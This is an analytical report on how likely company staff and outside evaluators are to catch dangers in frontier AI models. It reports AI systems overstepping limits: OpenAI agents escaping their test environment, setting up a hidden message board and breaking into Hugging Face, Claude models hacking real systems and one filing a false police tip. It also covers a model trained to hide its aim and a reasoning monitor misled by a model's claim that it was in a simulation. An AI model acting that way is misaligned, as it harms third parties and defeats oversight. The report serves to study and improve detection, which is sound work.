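With numbers this small, a single judgement about whether two reports describe the same problem can change the estimate of unseen problems. The estimate would be seven if the overlap were five, and about two if the overlap were seven.

The estimate is too low when the teams are similar. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of a model's 10 easy problems and a 10% chance of finding each of its 10 hard ones. On average, each team finds 10 problems, and about 8.2 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 12.2, only 0.4 more than the 11.8 the teams have found between them. In fact about eight problems remain, nearly all of them hard. A large overlap can mean that the teams have found almost everything or that they are good at finding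 the same things, and the lists alone aren't enough to tell which.

If the teams divide the work, for example with one covering biology and the other hacking, they will have almost no findings in common, and the estimate will be far too high instead of too low. The method works best when both teams search everything with different techniques and don't see each other's results until the end. A developer with two outside evaluators could arrange this without hiring anyone else.

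### Experiments on access

More access should raise *p*. Charnock and colleagues argue that it reduces false negatives, which are real dangers that testers miss. More time also reduces false positives, since testers can try to reproduce a surprising result before reporting it. But their paper classifies types of access and reviews other people's findings, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

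The best-known test is Anthropic's blind auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. They had invented the flaws, one of which was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and they also trained the model not to admit what it was doing. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing nothing about its aim or how it had acquired it.

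Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts, and using interpretability tools to see which concepts were active inside the model. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find the aim.

The result fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams are very few. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The winners also had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game how much each helped. And the players had good reason to expect that there was something to find, which a tester looking at a real model does not. Most outside evaluators of frontier models have about as little access as the fourth team had.

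Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which allowed many more attempts. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. If four independent investigators each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time. So the whole group did about as well as four independent investigators, which is the kind of limit that the effective number predicts. Some of the shortfall may instead come from the pooling step, because whoever pools the findings also has to pick the right one.

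*AuditBench*, a 2026 successor, complicates the case for deeper access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. The investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used a second model to generate varied prompts. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but several tools that produced good evidence on their own did not improve the investigator's results. Access can raise *p* only if the investigator knows how to use it. The human teams in the first game included people who did, and an AI agent in early 2026 may have been a poor substitute for them.

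In all these experiments, researchers planted the problem and knew the right answer. The incidents of 2026 are messier, but nobody had planted the behaviour.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the date of the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

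| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in OpenAI's store of software packages, which grows into a message board |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the board, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
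| 4–5 July | Agents overload the package store; the security team opens an incident and later rebuilds the store, which also erases the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

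OpenAI staff saw part of the problem about eight weeks before the company understood it. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems. It reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says OpenAI made the connection when its investigators asked Hugging Face to help revoke some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

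The simple model treats finding a danger as one event, but here it took three steps. Someone had to see the evidence, understand it, and get it to a person who could stop the test. If, to use invented figures, an observer has a 90% chance of seeing the evidence, a 30% chance of then understanding it, and a 40% chance of then getting it to that person, *p* is about 11%. So *p* can be around 10% even for people who nearly always see the evidence.

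More staff of the same kind would probably not have helped much, since at least two groups had already seen the message board. One person who knew about both the May observation and the June alert might have helped more than 50 additional testers.

Better tools might have helped, though OpenAI's evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The company had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the test gives little indication of how well the system would catch something new. Short outside tests of company monitoring have also found gaps.

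An earlier alert might not have been enough either. Staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the evaluation run. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule addresses the failure in June more directly than a better monitor would.

Testers who arrive shortly before a release would have had no chance to detect the danger, because the model was not intended for release and the first signs appeared during training. METR saw this weakness in treating release as the deadline.

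Even outsiders with access might have missed the behaviour if they had tested the model in its ordinary setup. OpenAI later found that using the ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. If the behaviour appeared in 10% of runs without these protections and 0.1% with them, a tester doing 100 runs would almost certainly see it without the protections, but would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it with them.

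Three outside researchers examined the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), they had six days to review well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. To read just a thousand transcripts in that time, each researcher would have had to read more than 55 a day. They therefore gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was itself involved in the incident and could have had the same blind spots as the agents it was reviewing.

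Access also affected their conclusions. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims changed greatly near the end, when OpenAI gave them a much fuller dataset. They never had access to the unreleased model, which ran 95% of the agents. OpenAI also limited the period they could study. It began on 26 June according to Jackson and Ford and on 7 July according to Fortune (2026), so under either date it left out the warning signs in May.

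### Claude's actions on outside systems

Anthropic had a similar problem without knowing it. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each one, a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because the environment was misconfigured.

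The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had downloaded and run it. Even after the removal, Anthropic didn't know where the package had come from.

Anthropic had held the evidence for up to three months. The incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, so someone who read a thousand runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. About 70 such readers would together have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. Once somebody had a reason to look, an AI-assisted search took a day.

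That search also missed a fourth incident. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across another set of runs with internet access and found the incident among them. It had happened about seven months earlier, in January. The preparations for METR's review turned it up before METR had examined anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. If the estimated 150 risk testers had each read 100 of these a day, they would have needed about 600 working days. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

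The method for estimating unseen problems is unreliable here because the two searches were far from independent. The same company ran both with AI help, and by the second one it knew what the incidents looked like. The first search found three incidents and the wide one found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean none remain. But an intrusion that left none of the signs in the first scan would never have reached the reviewer.

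Anthropic also checked which of its newer tools would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably. The filters that screen hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. But monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this too, so its error was directly correlated with the model's. A monitor that looked only at the model's actions would not have been misled by that reasoning.

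Having the right test mattered far more than having additional testers, because more people running the existing pre-release tests would have found nothing. Anthropic said that those tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that was ambiguous about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. After it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, so two runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of runs, so reaching the same probability would take nine runs. Anthropic warns that results from a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

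Better methods also changed Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents. In July, the company considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had rerun the model from different points in the transcripts, edited the evidence it saw, and examined its internal activity. Clearer signs that the setting was real did not change Mythos 5's behaviour much until they were unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited its task. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

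An outside evaluator with only the transcripts might have stopped at the July conclusion. Rerunning and editing a transcript requires access to the model, and studying the model's internal activity requires white-box access. The internal evidence was the weakest of the three, though, and Anthropic said it only weakly suggested a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state.

A separate case shows that a different test can make a model's unauthorised actions easier to notice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own hacking tests and reported the model's unauthorised actions on 4 August. AISI's setup allowed such actions to happen where testers could see them, whereas Anthropic believed its own tests were offline and had little reason to look for them.

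In October, Anthropic published more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier intrusions and said their impact had been minimal. The new cases are harder to search for, because a submitted form can look like ordinary use of a website.

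### The false police tip

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

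The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the event. Neither report gives the date Anthropic discovered the tip, so we can't tell how much of the delay came before the discovery and how much after. More observers or better tools could have shortened only the time before it. Anthropic's wide search might not have found the tip, since the published results covered only incidents at least as serious as the four break-ins.

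Having more people study the model would probably have made no difference. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had been on public sale for months, so it had far more outside observers than any unreleased system. None of them could see this task, which existed only in Anthropic's own testing. The risk came from letting a model act on random web pages with working forms. Someone reviewing the plan for the exercise might have spotted that without looking at the model.

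A simple filter would have had a better chance of catching the tip. It could have blocked every form submission to a real website, or listed each one for staff to check the same day. It would not have needed to judge the model's intentions, and it would have worked equally well on a model nobody considered dangerous. Outside observers could have found the tip only with access to Anthropic's logs, because on the police site it looked like any other spam.

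## Testing whether doubts inside are voiced and heard

Observers who spot a danger still have to speak up and be heard. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives' answer was that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. This account is third-hand, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, took it from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who had taken it from The New York Times. If the account is right, OpenAI had enough observers to notice the problem and still did not fix it.

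Unvoiced doubts also make a company's confidence hard to interpret. Suppose ten people review a model and nobody objects. Each has a 40% chance of having doubts if the model is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe. If people always voice their doubts, silence is about 99 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If they voice only one doubt in five, it is about twice as likely:

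$$\frac{(1-0.05)^{10}}{(1-0.40)^{10}} \approx 99 \qquad\qquad \frac{(1-0.01)^{10}}{(1-0.08)^{10}} \approx 2.1$$

The figures are invented and based on the assumption that the ten reviewers are independent, which makes silence look more informative than it would be in practice. Even so, an outsider who hears that nobody objected needs to know how easy it was to object.

### Groupthink and the evidence for it

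The psychologist Irving Janis set out the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), mainly to explain American foreign policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Janis thought a close-knit group was at risk of groupthink if it was badly organised and under pressure. The organisational faults were isolation from outside opinion, a leader who reveals a preference early, no set procedure for weighing options, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The pressure could come from an outside threat, when members saw little hope of a better plan than the leader's, or from a recent failure that had shaken their confidence.

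Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group cannot fail and that its cause is right. They explain away warnings and see their opponents as stupid or wicked. They keep doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for agreement, and pressure anyone who objects. Some become what Janis called mindguards, who keep unwelcome information from the group.

Several of the conditions are common at frontier AI companies. Secrecy isolates the people who know most, and competitors are the outside threat. Staff often join because they believe in the cause.

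Later researchers found it easier to give examples of the theory than to confirm it. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that its support came mostly from anecdote and intuition. Janis had largely picked decisions that turned out badly and then looked for symptoms, so his cases can't show how often groups with the same symptoms decide well. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records Janis didn't have. Political calculation by the presidents seemed to explain much of what Janis had attributed to group pressure.

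In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested Janis's proposed causes of groupthink by having judges rate historical accounts of government decisions. The symptoms were associated with faults in structure and procedure, but not with group closeness or outside threats. Robert Baron argued in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005) that the symptoms are common in ordinary groups, including many that meet few of Janis's conditions.

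So an estimator should give little weight to how close or devoted a company's staff are and more to its procedures, partly because an outsider can ask for documents about them.

### Four checks on a company

The simplest check is whether reviewers write down their judgements before discussing them. Anthropic's experts wrote down their findings on Mythos Preview and colleagues then commented, which at least leaves a record. It is less clear whether the experts knew each other's views, or the leadership's, when they wrote. A dated probability estimate from each reviewer would be better evidence than a polished joint document.

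Next, someone should argue the opposing case. Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate, but an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. A company would do better to find the employee most worried about a model and give that person a week and access to the logs. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team, which reads the unredacted risk reports, is a permanent version of this. Its value depends on whether it has ever changed a decision.

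A company should also log each warning together with the reply. The two OpenAI employees got a reply, but according to Constantin, the company's letter to members of Congress on 31 August, well after the breach, did not mention the warnings. A useful log would give the date, the concern, who answered, the reason, and what happened afterwards. An outsider could then ask how many warnings staff made last year and how many changed something. If a company with thousands of employees reported no warnings, I would suspect that the log was incomplete before I concluded that the models raised no concerns.

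Finally, forecasts need scores. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Suppose a safety team gives a 5% chance of a serious surprise for each of 20 model versions, and four of them produce one. The team's score is 0.18. A colleague who said 20% every time would have scored 0.16. The difference is small, but the team was overconfident. If 5% had been the right figure, the chance of four or more surprises would have been less than 2%. Without a written record of its forecasts, the team could easily misremember having been worried.

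### Agreement based on shared evidence

Whether unanimity is a sign of groupthink depends on how people came to agree. Ten engineers who agree that a program crashed because they have all read the same crash log are not showing groupthink.

Comparing reviewers' private estimates from before and after a meeting gives the clearest indication of whether doubts are voiced and heard. For example, ten reviewers might start with estimates from 1% to 30% for the chance that a model would sabotage its users' work. An hour later, they might all say 3%, the first figure the head of research mentioned. The change would be reasonable if someone had shown during the meeting that a faulty test caused the most alarming result. If the minutes contain no new fact, the reviewers probably deferred to the head of research.

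Agreement before the meeting is more reassuring, but not completely. The reviewers could have reached the same answer because they trained in the same places and read the same forums. If so, their errors will overlap, as correlated testers' errors do. The remedy is to show the same evidence to people who have different backgrounds and nothing to gain from the answer. Reviewers who agree for good reasons should also be able to name a result that would change their minds, and change them if it turns up.

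### The people concerned

The AI safety community is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, including people in policy and advocacy. Just under a third of the technical researchers work at one of four developers or at METR, Apollo Research or AISI, so people who test a model from outside will often know the developer's own testers.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues traced this community's roots to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly) and the study of existential risk. They examined how members meet and produce knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce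 each other, and members carry the same ideas into companies, universities and government.

This is good evidence of shared assumptions, but it doesn't measure whether members hide their doubts. Many of them argue in public at length. The shared assumptions would tend to make people overrate the danger of a new model, whereas a company's commercial interests push people to underrate it. At Anthropic, the estimated 150 people who test for risk are about 3% of the staff. If the safety team and the sales department each have their own groupthink, they will make different errors.

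Researchers move between AI companies and outside evaluators. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 describe their earlier jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*: Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at AISI, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. Moves from companies to evaluators are common too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, both once worked at OpenAI. These moves spread good methods quickly, but they also mean that a company that hires an outside evaluator may not get a point of view different from its own.

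Money also ties employees to their company. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic's staff are waiting for a stock market listing. Employees typically earn their shares over several years, and if they lose their job, they lose the shares they haven't yet earned. An employee who says a model is unsafe can lose more than several years' salary, while the benefit of the warning goes to everyone. Shareholders who say a model is safe may still sincerely believe it.

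### The certainty trough

The people who develop a technology can doubt it more than those who only use it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had many doubts about them because they knew how many assumptions the figures relied on. People who were committed to the missile programmes but only used the figures had few doubts. Outsiders, including supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, had many. Uncertainty was therefore lowest at a middle distance from the work, a dip that MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

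In an AI company, the testers would be at the near end and the engineers, salespeople and executives who rely on the model would be in the trough. The middle estimates for Anthropic are 3,200 users, including 150 people who test for risk. If 60% of the testers and 10% of the other users were seriously worried, a survey of all users would find that only 12% were. That figure would be correct but would hide the testers' opinion, which matters most. Any survey of insiders should therefore report the testers separately.

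MacKenzie's chart was a sketch with no scale, and it doesn't fit every field. Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers for *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), found that people who build a model can be too attached to it to see its faults, and that scientists who work with observations were sometimes more critical. At an AI company, the people who spent a year training a model have reasons to be proud of it, so the doubts may be concentrated among the staff whose job is to find its faults.

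This is also a reason to be careful about diagnosing groupthink. Where testers are worried and executives are not, people in the company do not all think alike, and the testers' doubts are not reaching the executives.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI documented a case of this itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

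OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the automated evaluations looked good before the launch, as did the A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them specifically reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, yet OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it. The company chose to rely on the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

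The people in charge heard these testers' doubts but overruled them because the doubts were vague and the evidence on the other side came with figures. Better figures would not necessarily have helped, because people like flattery, which made users' approval a poor check on this particular fault. The update had even introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose 90% of flattering updates and 60% of honest ones do well in an A/B test. A good result then raises the odds that an update is flattering by half.

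In OpenAI's defence, testers probably find something slightly off about many updates, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. The weight a feeling deserves depends on the tester's record. If a log showed that the testers had raised ten vague concerns in the past year and six had led to real problems, their unease should have counted for more than a favourable A/B test. If only one in fifty had, launching was defensible. OpenAI promised afterwards to give hands-on testing more weight and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

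### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang had co-led the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each gave their own account on social media of why they were dismissed.

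| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; no details, and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |
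| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any; he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |

OpenAI's account is shorter. It said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and did not connect the dismissals with METR. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the mishandling of information went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that the mishandling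 included that work. METR declined to comment.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the fullest description of the inquiry, which comes from The Wall Street Journal. In early September, an article in The Information described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him. The three deny being The Information's source and point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

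Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research and was one of the three outsiders who investigated the breach with METR. Messages to him could have been a leak, part of the job, or both, and neither side can prove which when messages delete themselves. OpenAI had reason to be nervous about security, because the inquiry came soon after one of its engineers was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

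Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI says they were. Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was making up its policies as it went along. A dated copy of the policy and a list of the approvals Korbak and Balesni received would do much to settle this, and OpenAI could show both to a neutral reviewer without publishing any secrets. It has not produced such evidence in public, possibly for legal reasons, so the public has to take the company's word that the rules were clear.

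Critics see the dismissals as a broken promise. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that Sam Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September, less than three weeks earlier. All three help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and the timing proves nothing about the motive for the dismissals. It is harder to answer their broader argument that, under a voluntary system, the company decides both what to share and whom to punish for sharing it.

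OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside assessors in the company. A research leader also wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors. Many safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

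The dismissals' effect on the remaining staff does not depend much on who is right. An employee who can't tell which rule the three broke will avoid anything similar. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, although nobody has measured this and the three have an obvious interest in the claim. If four people have doubts about a model and each has a 50% chance of voicing them, there is a 6% chance that nobody does. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 20%, that rises to 41%.

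At least before the dismissals, many employees were willing to take a public position. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI signatories to a July petition for ways to slow frontier development, which would be 5% to 9% of the staff. That is more than six times the estimated number of people at OpenAI who test for risk, so most signatories were probably relying on what they had heard from colleagues and the news. Signing with hundreds of others is also much safer than objecting alone in a meeting.

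### Routes out for an insider

An employee whose manager will not listen can go higher in the company, to a government body, or to the public. Until 2024, OpenAI made going public very expensive, even for people who had already left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that the company's exit papers barred departing staff from criticising it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, and estimated that the shares he could lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released former employees from the terms.

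Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many AI risks involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after every other route has failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

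California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, grants some of this. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The danger does not have to be illegal, which addresses the gap described in the 2024 letter.

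The law cancels any contract term that would prevent such a report. If an employee can show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and pass reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter. This is close to the log of warnings and replies described above, except that outsiders can't read it. From 2027, the Attorney General has to publish anonymised annual figures on the reports the state receives.

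| Route | What protects the insider | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal channel | SB 53, for staff in risk roles | Most other staff; dangers below the catastrophic threshold |
| Board of directors | Quarterly reports under SB 53 | Directors may see only a summary and have no view of the model |
| California's Attorney General or a federal authority | SB 53; older state law also covers any employee who reports a breach of the law | The authority may lack the expertise or access to check the claim |
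| Securities and Exchange Commission | Federal rules against retaliation and against contracts that block reports | Only possible breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors |
| European authorities | The EU's whistleblower directive, which since August 2026 covers breaches of the AI Act and includes contractors and former staff | Dangers that break no rule; staff employed outside the EU may not qualify |
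| Outside evaluator | The employer's permission | Almost everything, if the employer disputes what it permitted |
| Press or public | In the EU, the directive as a last resort; very little in the United States | The job, unearned shares, and possible lawsuits over trade secrets |

OpenAI's two best-known disputes over dismissals show how much it matters who receives a warning. Korbak and Balesni probably counted as staff in risk roles, and SB 53 could have protected a warning from either of them to an executive. The law doesn't list METR or Greenblatt among the people an employee may tell. An outside evaluator may be best able to understand a worrying transcript, but sending it to one is among an employee's least protected options.

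Taking concerns to the board is also risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, says he wrote a memo about the company's poor security and shared it with directors after a serious incident. According to the summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI reprimanded him for this, looked for a reason to dismiss him, and told him he would have kept his job if not for the memo. The official reason was a leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* names Pavel Izmailov as the other researcher dismissed. Aschenbrenner maintains that the document he shared outside the company was harmless. As in the 2026 case, the company gave information handling as the reason while the researcher pointed to safety, and the public could not see the file.

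Journalists can publish what regulators ignore, but a leak sets off a search for the source, and other people may suffer for it too. The staff who know most about the risks may also be the least likely to leak. Buck finds that company researchers from the safety community usually share only what their employer would approve of, while other researchers occasionally let slip important secrets.

The remaining option is to resign. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public statements, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). They included Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who posted a two-page letter. Another Anthropic researcher resigned after the Hugging Face breach, and NPR reports that the warnings that followed drew lawmakers' attention. But someone who resigns loses access to the models that day and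 usually remains bound by confidentiality. Their knowledge goes out of date within months, and the company has one fewer sceptic reading its transcripts.

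## Testing whether outside observers are independent

Outside evaluators can publish a warning and keep their jobs, which most worried employees can't. But the company whose model they test usually decides whether they will see the next one, which gives them a reason to be gentle. Capture begins when that reason affects their judgement, which can happen without a bribe and without the people involved noticing.

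### How access turns into influence

A company chooses who may test its unreleased model. The evaluator then hires people and builds tests that are much less useful without access to such models. By the time the results are ready, everyone involved knows that the company can decline to invite the evaluator back. The evaluator has no right to access, so it also can't insist on three weeks of testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He saw the short testing periods and limited connections as consequences of the same problem.

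A modest change in the chance of another invitation can cost an evaluator a lot. If a company invites an evaluator back with probability *r* each time, and never again after the first refusal, the expected number of further evaluations is

$$E = r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

With *r* at 0.9, the evaluator can expect nine more. If a critical report permanently lowers *r* to 0.7, the number falls to 2.3. If the report affects only the next invitation, it falls to seven. (The probabilities are invented.)

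The public can also get a more favourable picture even if no evaluator changes its behaviour. Suppose half the evaluators are strict and half lenient, and companies invite back 70% of the strict ones and 90% of the lenient ones after each round. After five rounds, 78% of the remaining evaluators are lenient, and all of those remaining could truthfully say that nobody had ever pressured them.

A company may also control what the evaluator publishes, by approving the whole text or removing parts of it. It may never need to use this power, because an evaluator who expects an argument over a sentence can leave it out. Money can also reduce an evaluator's independence, since a company can pay a fee, supply free computing, or offer the evaluator's staff better-paid jobs.

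*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) combines several threats to independence in a made-up example. A brother and sister ask their father to invest in their AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave up. He also worries that he won't get any future invitations if his evaluation is lukewarm, and decides to be favourable.

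The example targets AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, that it is lenient about family and friends, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. These gaps are worth asking about, although they aren't evidence that any evaluator has exploited them.

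### Six things to check

The checklist below covers the main ways a company can influence an evaluator. The best evidence for each answer is the written agreement between them, since a public description of it may leave out embarrassing clauses.

| What to check | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
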